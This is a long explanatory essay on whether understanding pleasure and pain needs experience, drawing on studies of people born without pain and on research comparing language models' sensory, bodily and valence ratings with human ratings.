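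### What "why it is valued" means

How much a learner has to know depends partly on what makes a bath good for someone. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone non-instrumentally, meaning good in itself and not for what it leads to. Mitchell illustrates the difference with a torturer who drills into a person's tooth. The drilling damages the tooth and causes fear and anxiety, all of which is bad for the victim, but the unpleasant pain is arguably also bad in itself. Someone who knew only about the damage and the fear might therefore miss one reason to object to the drilling.

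Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people in itself and only pain or unpleasantness is bad. On this view, people have reason to value a hot bath for its pleasantness and for any pleasure it leads to later, such as that of a good night's sleep. A learner therefore has to know how pleasant baths are, for whom and for how long. To understand why the bath is good, the learner must also understand what is good about pleasantness, and Mørch's argument is strongest here. If the answer is that pleasure feels like *this*, a learner that has never felt any pleasure cannot fully grasp it.

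Not all accounts of pleasure lead to this conclusion. On attitudinal theories, which Bramble discusses in *Unknown pleasures* (2019), a sensation counts as a pleasure because of the person's attitude towards it. If so, a learner mainly needs to know about people's attitudes, which people often report. Bramble objects that people can have pleasures and pains they are entirely unaware of at the time. A man might realise only when the fridge stops humming that the noise has been bothering him all evening. People can't report pleasures and pains they never notice, so anyone who learns about pleasantness from reports will miss them.

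On a desire-based theory, a bath is good for a person because she wants it, or because it gets her something else she wants. The learner has to find out what people want for its own sake, how strongly they want it and what they would give up for it. None of this obviously requires having had the experience. Some versions of the theory, however, count only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed. If being fully informed about saunas includes knowing what they are like, the person with the desire needs the experience. As with Mill's judges, though, the learner needs only to know what such a person would want.

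Many philosophers hold that people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and that it would not then be bad. They often infer the desire-based view that pain is bad only because people dislike it, and not because of how it feels. Kahane (2009) argues that this inference fails, and that pain could still be bad because of how it feels. If he is right, a learner who knew exactly how strongly everyone dislikes toothache would not yet know what makes it bad.

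The third family of theories gives a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and health, and many also include pleasure. A learner then has to know what belongs on the list and which items a bath provides, and can learn most of this from books and arguments. A bath shared with friends at a public bathhouse might count under friendship, health and pleasure, and only pleasure raises Mørch's question again. A learner who relies on text may still mistake friendship and health for the whole good of the bath, because both are easy to put into words.

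### How people born without pain judge other people's pain

Some real people come close to Mary's situation. The vision scientist Knut Nordby, for example, could not see colours at all. For pain, the nearest case is congenital insensitivity to pain, an extremely rare condition that *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) defines as the inability to perceive pain from birth. People with the condition feel no pain from inflammation or burning heat. If people had to feel pain to know how bad it is, those with the condition should be poor judges of other people's pain.

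Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). They compared patients who had the condition with people who feel pain normally, in a sample that ran from adolescents to middle-aged adults of both sexes. The researchers gave them three kinds of task:

1. Rate how painful an imaginary situation would be, from a description in words. The patients' knowledge of other people's pain did not differ from that of the comparison group.
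2. Judge from facial expressions whether people were in pain. The two groups were very similar in how readily they inferred pain.
3. Watch video clips of painful events in which the injured person showed no visible or audible sign of pain, and rate the pain. The patients gave significantly lower ratings, their ratings varied more from one patient to another, and they had weaker aversive reactions to the clips.

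The first result counts against any simple claim that people must have felt pain to know how bad it is. The patients had learned from other people that some injuries hurt more than others, well enough to match people who had felt pain all their lives. The condition is so rare that studies of it have to be small, and a small study can miss a modest difference. But this one was large enough to detect a difference in the third task.

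The third task probably separates the groups because viewers see only a silent clip, such as a hand caught in a door, with no written description of the injury and no grimace to show how the victim is reacting. Most viewers can judge the pain from their own memories of crushed fingers. The patients have no such memories, and on average they underestimated the pain.

Patients with more emotional empathy judged others' pain to be greater, both from faces and from the clips, while the comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily need a normal experience of pain to empathize with others in pain. They add that an observer without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain when emotional cues are lacking, unless the observer is unusually empathic.

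A 2009 brain-scanning study by Danziger and colleagues suggests how the more empathic patients judge other people's pain. The Psychologist reports that 13 patients and 13 healthy people watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. In both groups, the sight of pain activated the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, two areas that in most people also respond to their own pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, the patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps people infer what others feel. These patients seem to reach the same judgement more deliberately.

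The scans do not prove that patients and controls understood pain equally well. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that the shared areas may respond to anything striking, not just pain, and that the brains of people who have never felt pain may have developed differently. It also reports that hypnosis that dulls people's own pain weakens their brain responses to other people's pain. So in people who feel pain, their own pain system seems to play some part when they see others in pain.

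Gerrans describes a related group, people born without a particular limb, who still feel distress at pictures of injuries to that limb. They appear to understand the pain by inference, for example by thinking about what others have experienced. Marco Loggia, a researcher interviewed about the 2009 study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, gave the more ordinary example of a man trying to understand menstrual pain, and suggested that he may rely on the same brain areas as the patients do.

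People who have felt pain don't necessarily judge it well in others either. *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l'on a jamais éprouvée ?*, an article in the French medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, reports that care staff consistently underestimate their patients' pain, and that the underestimate grows as the pain gets worse. Doctors recognised only in the 1980s that newborn babies feel pain, although the doctors had presumably all felt pain themselves. Someone who has been burned knows what a burn was like for them, but still has to work out what another person is feeling.

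### Which kinds of grasp need experience

These results suggest that people can rate a pain from a description without having felt it. Similarly, a person who has never had a bath could learn from others how pleasant people find baths and what they would give up for one, though this is a guess, since Danziger's group tested only pain. Even so, a high score on a verbal rating task is poor evidence that whoever achieved it has felt anything, because people who have never felt pain can also score highly.

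Unfamiliar cases are harder to judge. A learner who has never been cold and is asked about the cold-store workers' warm-water suit is in a similar position to a patient watching a silent clip. The learner could reason that a chilled body welcomes heat and correctly predict that the workers will like the suit. Danziger's results suggest that the learner is likely to underestimate how much they like it, and may think the suit merely nice when the workers would gladly have given up their break for it. Better reasoning may partly make up for this, as empathy did for some patients.

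Similarly, some explanations require having felt something and others do not. A learner without the experience can say that the workers are cold, that the suit restores their temperature, that they want this for its own sake, and that they would still want it if it did nothing for their health. That is enough to advise an employer. If Mørch is right, only someone who has felt pleasure or relief can have an explanation that leaves no further question about why the workers want it. But her argument does not show that this person must have felt the warmth of that particular suit. Earl Conee, a critic of the ability hypothesis, describes a woman who can picture a shade of red she has never seen because she knows the shades on either side of it. In the same way, someone who has enjoyed a warm bed on a winter morning probably knows enough to understand why the workers value the suit.

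The same point limits what we can conclude from the patients. They cannot feel a burn, but their condition does not stop them from feeling sad, frightened or lonely, and they may understand other people's pain partly through those feelings. Their success is good evidence that this understanding does not require one particular kind of bad experience. It is much weaker evidence about a learner that has never felt anything bad, and no study of humans can include such a learner.

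## How closely do language models match human descriptions of sensation?

People born unable to feel pain can match other people's ratings of pains from written descriptions, so words can evidently convey a good deal about a sensation to someone who has never felt it. Language models are a more extreme case because they have no skin, tongue or nose.

Researchers tend to ask a model how alike two sensations are, or how strongly a word involves each of the senses, and compare its ratings with people's. They seldom ask it to describe a sensation, such as a hot bath, in its own words, because such descriptions are hard to mark right or wrong. Ratings capture only part of a sensory description. For example, a rating of 4.5 out of 5 for how strongly "bath" involves touch leaves out the sting in the toes and the moment when the water stops feeling hot.

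### Which sensations are alike

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine explorers on a planet whose inhabitants have vanished and left only a huge archive of text. Anything the explorers can work out about the inhabitants' senses must be recoverable from the archive. In the same way, a language model's success at predicting human perception gives a lower limit on how much text reveals about it. The researchers tested three GPT models on pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre, which is what distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. The procedure was:

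1. Tell the model what the stimuli are and how to rate their similarity, for example from 0 to 1.
2. Show it three pairs with the ratings that people gave them.
3. Give it a new pair in writing, such as two colours in the codes that web designers use, and ask for a rating.
4. Collect ten ratings for each pair, average them and correlate the averages with the human data.

The reported correlations between human similarity ratings and those of a GPT model were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, with each figure coming from one of the GPT models tested. Numbers can specify a pitch, a loudness or a colour, so a model can partly match people's ratings just by noticing that two numbers are close. The models had learned more than this about pitch, however. Like people, they rated notes exactly an octave apart as especially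 similar, even though other notes are closer in frequency. They could have learned this from text, since musicians have written about octaves for centuries.

The taste data came from an older experiment in which people tried to identify ten flavours, including salt, sugar, an artificial sweetener and quinine, which is bitter. The more often people mistake one flavour for another, the more similar the two must taste. The similarity of flavours *x* and *y* is

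*s* = √(*p*(*x*→*y*) × *p*(*y*→*x*) ÷ (*p*(*x*→*x*) × *p*(*y*→*y*)))

where *p*(*x*→*y*) is how often people who taste *x* call it *y*. Suppose that people name sugar and sweetener correctly 60% of the time and mistake each for the other 30% of the time. Their similarity is then √(0.09 ÷ 0.36), or 0.5. If people confuse sugar and quinine only 1% of the time in each direction, and name both correctly as often as before, the similarity is about 0.02.

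A correlation of 0.54 with such data is moderate, but it is hard to say how much better a model could do, because people also disagree with each other. For consonants, the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.46, so the model's 0.57 was as good as could be expected. Marjieh and colleagues had no such figure for taste. Their ten flavours also cover only a small part of what people eat, and their six areas did not include touch or smell.

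### Ratings of words for the senses and for movement

Rating norms cover far more vocabulary. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two large sets, the Glasgow norms from 829 people and the Lancaster norms from 3,500. About 4,442 words appear in both. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human volunteers and had them rate the words on 18 features in three groups:

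- seven non-sensory features, such as how exciting, how concrete or how good the thing is;
- six senses, namely sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception;
- five parts of the body that people might use in acting on the thing, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg.

The models matched human ratings most closely on non-sensory features. GPT-4's correlation with the human averages was 0.93 for concreteness, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, which were among its better bodily features. The other models matched human ratings of bodily features less closely than GPT-4 did.

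Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person would. They compared each model on each feature separately and found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 produced all six of these results for the senses and movement. On touch and sight, it agreed with individuals more closely than they agreed with each other. A rating close to a group's average usually agrees with any one member better than another member does, so GPT-4 may have learned what people in general say about touch. That is useful, but it tells us little about whether GPT-4 could follow one person's way of feeling things.

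### How representational similarity works

Comparing one feature at a time can miss how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses might both get high ratings for smell, but most people would say that pasta is more like noodles than like roses. Representational similarity analysis tests whether a model arranges words in the same way as people do. Here is an invented example with three words and only two of the senses, rated from 0 to 5:

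| Word | Person: smell, taste | Model: smell, taste |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Noodles | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Roses | 5, 1 | 5, 2 |

The first step is to treat each pair of ratings as a point on a graph and measure the straight-line distance between every two words. For the person, the distance from pasta to roses is √((2 − 5)² + (5 − 1)²), which is 5. The full set is:

| Pair | Person's distance | Model's distance |
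|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Noodles and roses | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The second step is to rank the distances and correlate the two rankings. From nearest to farthest, the person's order is pasta–noodles, noodles–roses, pasta–roses, while the model's is pasta–roses, pasta–noodles, noodles–roses. The rank correlation is −0.5, a poor result, because the model placed pasta closer to roses than to noodles. If the model had rated everything one point lower than the person did, all the distances would have matched and the correlation would have been 1. The method therefore compares the relative distances between words and does not detect whether a model's ratings are too high or too low overall.

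Xu and colleagues did this for each volunteer and each model, using all the features in a group. For the two GPT models, the average correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. The often-quoted decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features therefore holds on average, but in the GPT models most of it is in the motor features. Xu and colleagues suggest that either people write less about how they move or knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

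### Where models and people disagree about a word

A second study used the Lancaster norms to look at the senses one by one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, asked four GPT models how strongly people experience 3,611 words through each sense. They had each model rate every word ten times. For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups with each other. The two larger models did as follows:

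| Sense | GPT-4 and people | GPT-4o and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sight | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

On taste and smell, both models agreed with people about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o also did so on interoception, which is surprising if sensations from inside the body are as hard to learn from text as some researchers expect. However, the human figures are a lenient standard. Averages from groups of ten people are noisy, so a model that knew the true population average would agree with one group better than another group of ten would. The smaller models did much worse, and GPT-3.5's ratings for touch had no positive correlation with people's.

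Correlations also don't show how high the ratings are. GPT-4o's average rating for touch was 2.26, compared with 1.21 from people, and its ratings for hearing and interoception were similarly inflated. The words on which both large models differed most from people suggest a reason. People experience a vineyard mostly by sight, with a little smell. The models also rated it fairly high for taste, and when the researchers asked why, the answer mentioned grapes and wine. The models rated "clothier" high for touch because clothiers handle fabric, and "nostril" high for smell. Lee and colleagues call these loose semantic associations. A model's explanation of its rating may not describe how it produced that rating, but the pattern is clear from the ratings alone.

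Other errors seem to come from relying on definitions. The models rated "saline" high for taste, since saline is salty, but people rated it low because they mostly know it from hospitals. People rated "wheat" higher for taste than the models did, apparently because they thought of bread, while the models' ratings seem to fit raw grain. The most telling example for bodily experience is "leukaemia", which people rated high for interoception and the models rated low. The word probably makes people think of pain or fear inside the body. A model can identify which organs a disease affects, and even write a moving paragraph about it, without giving enough weight to the fact that the patient feels ill.

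### Whether training on images helps

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how closely people's ratings for each feature tracked their ratings for sight, and found that the features most closely linked to sight were also the ones that improved most in the newer models. The link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the GPT models and 26% between the Google models. Touch was one of the features that improved, which would make sense if a model can learn something about how velvet feels from images of it.

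But GPT-4 is also much larger than GPT-3.5, and better at reasoning, so images may not deserve the credit. Three other comparisons suggest that they deserve little of it:

- Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the average of the earlier models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. Photographs should have helped mainly with colour.
- GPT-4o trained on more kinds of data than GPT-4 and probably has a similar size, yet Lee and colleagues found that it agreed with people less well about sight.
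- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared models that can process images with the text-only models from which developers had built them. Across four such pairs, the addition of images raised accuracy on questions about the senses by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

The last comparison is the fairest because the models in each pair have so much in common. The 1,400 questions include which fruit has the roughest skin and whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, answered 69% correctly, compared with 86% for people. Models generally did worse on sight than on the other senses, partly because many of the sight questions involve mentally folding or rotating shapes. One small Llama model scored 38% on sight and 71% on the other senses, where people scored 88%. The models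 probably did better on taste, touch and smell partly because Yang and colleagues tested those senses with simple facts that many people have written down.

### What models mention without being asked

All these tasks specify which sense the model should consider. But someone who asks in conversation what a massage is like expects the answer to cover the important sensations without having to list them. Models in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues rated nouns fairly well when the researchers named the features, although the nouns were abstract. When the models had to generate the features themselves, none exceeded a correlation of 0.37 with people.

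In the listing task, volunteers, and later the models, saw an abstract noun and gave four properties, situations or associations. For "art", someone might say *painting*, *awe*, *concert* and *creativity*. Coders put each answer into one of four categories: senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social matters, or mere verbal association. The researchers then calculated each category's share of the answers for each noun, and correlated the models' shares with people's across 293 nouns. In a second experiment, with different nouns and categories, the best correlation between models and people was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

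The models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but often for different words. Their answers were much closer to each other than to people's, even across companies, so random variation cannot explain the gap. An AI model did most of the coding, but the correlations barely changed when human coders recoded the answers of three leading models. Larger models were better at ratings but not reliably better at listing. In one family of models, the researchers also found internal features that track people's ratings, and increasing these features' activity made the models list more answers of the matching kind. The models therefore appear to contain sensory information that, without prompting, they do not use as people do.

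A language model's description of a sensation can sound right without being the one that people would give. *Evaluating Model Alignment with Human Perception* (Shiono, Brassard and colleagues, 2025) compared the Japanese terms that people used for the look and feel of objects in pictures with terms from language models. The two sets overlapped only a little, but human judges found the models' terms natural.

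### Tests with real fabrics and odours

Almost all the human ratings so far came from people thinking about words. In *Exploring Human-AI Perception Alignment in Sensory Experiences* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), 40 volunteers instead reached into a black box, felt two fabrics and described aloud how one differed from the other, for instance that it was slightly lighter, rougher and easier to fold. The AI system was given the identity of the reference fabric and had up to five guesses to identify the other from among 20. After each wrong guess, the volunteer felt the guessed fabric and described the difference again.

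The system succeeded in 18 of 80 rounds (22.5%), which is no better than chance, since five different random guesses among the 19 fabrics other than the reference would succeed about 26% of the time. It identified silk satin every time but failed every time on more than half of the fabrics. When it was wrong, volunteers rated its interpretation of their words 5.25 out of 10 on average.

This is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about the models behind chatbots. The system used an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings, and did not reason about the descriptions. It added the numbers for the volunteer's words to those for the reference fabric, then chose the fabric whose written description was closest to the result. Those descriptions came largely from trade sources and covered fibres, manufacture and common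 uses as well as feel. A chatbot that could ask "is it cooler than the first one?" might do much better. The experiment also had no human guessers, and many people would struggle to distinguish two kinds of cotton from a stranger's remarks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the system did badly because training text mentions fabrics far less often than colours.

*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbot models on 1,010 questions whose answers come from established data on what people smell. The topics include whether a substance has any odour, which of two substances smells stronger, and which words describe a smell. The best of 21 model configurations got 64.4% right, which is a modest score because more than half of the questions have only two possible answers.

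Makri and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the name of the substance and once with a code for its molecular structure. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint, while its mirror image smells of caraway, and the code distinguishes them. All the models did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. This suggests that they mainly recall what people have written about a named substance, which works only if somebody has described its smell. But chemists also find it very hard to predict a smell from a molecule's structure, so the models' difficulty with the codes is not specific to learners that cannot smell.

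### How much depends on the model, the wording and the measure

Many of these results come from old models. Xu and colleagues collected their GPT ratings in mid-2023. They later found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that progress on the senses was slow for a while. The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is the rating task of Chlapanis and colleagues, where the best model came fairly close to people. Current models therefore rate words well overall, but the score is an average over 14 features, including morality and time as well as touch and taste, so the bodily features could still lag behind.

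The choice of statistic matters most for taste and smell. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the same two sets of norms and again found lower agreement for the senses. In *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, Hollander (2025) used only the Lancaster norms and concluded that models struggle with this kind of bodily knowledge. But most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so people rate them close to 0. A rank correlation counts a meaningless difference between two such words as much as the difference between "brick" and "lemon". An ordinary correlation gives more weight to words like "lemon", and the models did considerably better on taste and smell when it was used. Xu's and Lee's groups both used rank correlations, so their low figures for these two senses partly reflect the method.

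Conde and colleagues call the results for the senses very poor because correlations should ideally be between 0.8 and 1. But if the taste ratings of two groups of ten people have a rank correlation of only 0.47, that range is an unrealistic target for any model. Still, disagreement between human raters doesn't explain some of the failures. People gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01.

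Models can also react to the wording of a question in ways that people do not. When Xu and colleagues used the original Lancaster question, "to what extent do you experience" a word through a given sense, the models kept replying that they had no body. The researchers got ratings after changing "you" to "human beings". A low score may therefore show that a model handled the question badly, even if it had learned the answer. A high score can also mislead, because the norms are public and a model may have seen some of the ratings during training. Marjieh's group avoided this problem for pitch and consonants by collecting new human data. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids it by predicting ratings with simple statistical models based on which words occur together, instead of asking a large language model.

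In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, further on human ratings of English words. On other English words, its representational similarity to people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses and the English test also covered movement. The model had probably already learned much of the relevant information from text, and the training probably taught it how to use the rating scale. A few thousand ratings could hardly have taught it which sensations go with thousands of other words.

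Training the model on ratings raised the correlation for touch from 0.32 to 0.83, but for taste only from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because few words in the training set had much to do with taste. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved.

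## Can language models tell how pleasant an experience is?

Language models' ratings match people's more closely on how good or bad a word is than on how strongly it involves touch or taste. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, had GPT-4o rate thousands of English words from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive) and compared the results with three sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.87. The human sets correlate with each other at 0.86 to 0.92, so the model's ratings matched each human set about as closely as the human sets match each other.

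Other tests give similar results. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and found correlations of 0.90 for words and 0.89 for photographs. In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, volunteers and GPT-4 rated ambiguous words in a stated sense, such as "mean" as nasty or as average. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the published norms, compared with 0.55 for individual volunteers, and GPT-4 did better than about 80% of them. GPT-4 is therefore usually a better guide than one person to how people in general rate a word.

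### What a word rating measures

Martínez and colleagues asked how reading a word makes a person feel. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten openly available models to rate how positive ("good, praising") over 100,000 words are. Neither question is about the experience the word names, so people can answer from general opinion.

The words also cover a wide range. The instructions for GPT-4o gave "AIDS" and "wreck" as examples of a 1, and "vacation" and "laugh" as examples of a 9. Fairly crude methods can tell such words apart. An older method, based on which words tend to occur near each other and fitted to human ratings, reached a correlation of 0.84 with one of the three sets of human ratings.

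Correlations usually fall when the items are more alike. When Martínez and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how concrete expressions are, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 overall but only 0.56 for 486 common idioms, partly because most idioms have similar scores. A hot bath, a nap and a foot massage are all pleasant, so a correlation of 0.9 across the dictionary does not show that a model would rank them correctly.

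An average rating also doesn't show how much people disagree. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 volunteers, and its answers varied much less than people's did. A model could match the average rating for, say, a plunge into an icy lake without showing that some people love it and others hate it. The average also leaves out whether the raters were hungry or cold.

The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model's ratings match people's, especially for less familiar words. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* tested GPT-4 on words unique to Singapore English. Its valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.42 with a general prompt and 0.78 with a more specific one. The model had evidently learned more about these words than its ratings under the general prompt showed.

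### Fifteen brownies

Food is closer to a bodily pleasure than a list of words is. In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, Torrico (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen invented brownie recipes. The first was a standard mixture of 30% chocolate, 25% butter, 20% sugar, 15% flour and 10% eggs. The others changed the amounts or replaced some ingredients, in a few cases with mealworm powder or fish oil. Torrico asked the model to pretend to taste each brownie and describe it without mentioning the ingredients, then gave each description back to the model in a second request and asked for a quality score out of 10.

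Every brownie scored between 8.5 and 9.5. The recipes with uncommon ingredients scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The descriptions were also mostly positive. Torrico suggests that this may be because books, websites and social media tend to describe food favourably. In ACES News' *Brownie points for ChatGPT's food analysis skills*, he also mentions hedonic asymmetry, people's tendency to respond positively to food because it fills them up and gives them energy, which would mean the model was copying a human habit.

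The scores are weak evidence because the second request did not include the recipe. Unless the description hinted at fish oil, the model had no basis for lowering the brownie's score because of it. The descriptions are more revealing, since the model was given the ingredients when it wrote them. But nobody baked or tasted the brownies, so there were no human ratings to compare with the model's, and Torrico recommends a human panel as the next step. Some people might like a mealworm brownie, particularly if nobody told them what was in it, but it seems much less likely that all fifteen recipes deserve nearly full marks.

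ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may well be less generous about fish oil.

### Beauty and bodily sensation

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, by Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, compares language models' answers with human ones. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 511 Japanese speakers each saw 18 photographs from a set of 347. They rated each photograph from 1 to 9 for beauty, valence and arousal (how stirred up it made them feel). They also chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt sensations. Abe and his colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were current in early 2025.

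People reported feeling joy, admiration and satisfaction at photographs they found beautiful, and disgust, anxiety and disappointment at ugly ones. The models' answers mostly followed the same pattern, with some exceptions. For example, the models strongly linked beauty with awe, whereas people's answers showed no significant link.

The models' beauty scores also rose and fell with people's, but they were higher. Abe and colleagues put the difference at about 1.3 to 1.4 points. The line they fitted to the averages was

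model's score = 0.97 × people's score + 1.36

which gives about 6.2 for a photograph that people rate 5, a slightly smaller difference of 1.2. Since the slope is close to 1, the models were about equally generous to ugly and beautiful photographs.

The results for the body were quite different:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | More sensation in the upper abdomen, and no significant link elsewhere | Usually no positive link with the upper abdomen, and less association with the hands and feet |
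| Arousal | More sensation in the lower abdomen only | Often more association with parts all over the body |
| Valence | No significant link with any part | Varied from model to model |

The last row is the most relevant to pleasantness, and it shows no human pattern for the models to reproduce. The striking differences are in beauty and arousal. The study is therefore good evidence that these models gave unusual answers about the body. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge bodily pleasures, partly because looking at a photograph is very different from getting into a bath.

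### Why the models' answers about the body differ

A general positivity bias could explain the high beauty scores but not the difference in bodily sensations. Adding 1.3 points to all of a model's beauty scores would not change their correlation with its answers about bodily sensations.

Models can also rate pleasant things lower than people do. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, GPT-4 rated the valence of photographs from 0 to 100. People gave the pleasant ones an average of 89.6, and GPT-4 gave them 75.8. For photographs of mistreated animals, the average was 21.3 from people and 26.9 from GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings were less extreme than people's at both ends of the scale, and its overall average was slightly lower. So the high scores for brownies and beautiful photographs may depend on the model, the subject and how the researchers asked.

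Kriegmair and Wulff offer a way to measure such biases. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the word + bias of the model + the model's own view of that word + noise

Models can differ in how high they rate words overall, or in how they rate particular words, as when one model gives only fish oil an unusually low rating. For valence, the second kind of difference accounted for just 4.8% of the variation, the lowest share in any of the 14 sets of norms. Different models therefore tend to agree on what is positive, and they probably make similar mistakes. If all ten rated food too positively, comparing them with each other would not reveal it, and researchers would need ratings from people.

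Abe and colleagues asked people and models different questions, which is a more serious explanation for the results about the body. People clicked where they felt something, while the models chose which of seven body parts were "associated" with the photograph and rated the strength of each association with a whole number. A model might well answer "hands" for a photograph of a piano, although someone looking at it feels nothing there. The researchers also turned both kinds of answer into shares, so a body part could seem less involved only because another part got more clicks or a higher number. They acknowledge that the different methods may have influenced the results. However, the results for emotions agreed fairly well, even though people chose three emotions and the models rated all 32 from 1 to 9.

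Tuning could also have discouraged the models from talking about a body. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published principles for training it, one of which favoured the response "least likely to imply that you have a body". This principle may have affected Claude's answers, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other companies trained GPT-4o and Gemini, and their answers about the body differed from people's too. Another of Anthropic's principles discouraged Claude from implying that it has feelings, yet Claude's emotion ratings were much like people's.

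Abe and colleagues emphasise one explanation, that text lacks the necessary information. People differ in how well they notice sensations inside the body and in the words they use for them, and nobody else can check what they feel. Few people would write that a photograph of a lake gave them a feeling in the upper abdomen, so a model has little chance to learn the link. The explanation also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models match people less well on bodily features of words than on other features.

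But some of what people report about their bodies probably comes from language. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of body-map studies, suggests that the maps may reflect physical changes such as a faster heartbeat, urges to act, or metaphors from language and culture. A model could easily learn the metaphors. GPT-4o also did about as well as groups of people when it rated how strongly words involve sensations inside the body, so text contains some of this information. Text may lack the detail, such as which part of the abdomen responds to what.

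### Comparing base models with tuned ones

A base model is one that has been through pre-training but not tuning. Researchers could give the same questions to a base model and to the tuned version of it. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Text lacks the information | Unlike people | Unlike people in much the same way |
| Tuning discourages talk of a body | More like people | Less like people |
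| Text is too positive | Scores too high | Scores too high |
| Tuning makes answers too positive | Scores about right | Scores too high |

The comparison would not test whether the result arose because people and models were asked different questions. To test that, researchers would have to give both the same task, either by having people rate the seven body parts or by having models mark points on the picture of a body.

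Comparing a base model with a tuned one is difficult because a base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Researchers can get around this by presenting the task as a half-completed questionnaire, but they should then give the tuned model the same questionnaire. If they question the tuned model in a chat instead, they could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the tuning. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced what small models wrote about themselves through each stage of training. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the example conversations that developers used for tuning. When she removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the tuned models largely went back to behaving like base models.

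Base models may also have chatbot habits, because one of the pre-training collections that Šekrst examined contained conversations with AI assistants. The term "base model" can also mean something else. Wu and colleagues use it for GPT-4o-mini before they trained it on human ratings, but OpenAI had already tuned that model as a chatbot.

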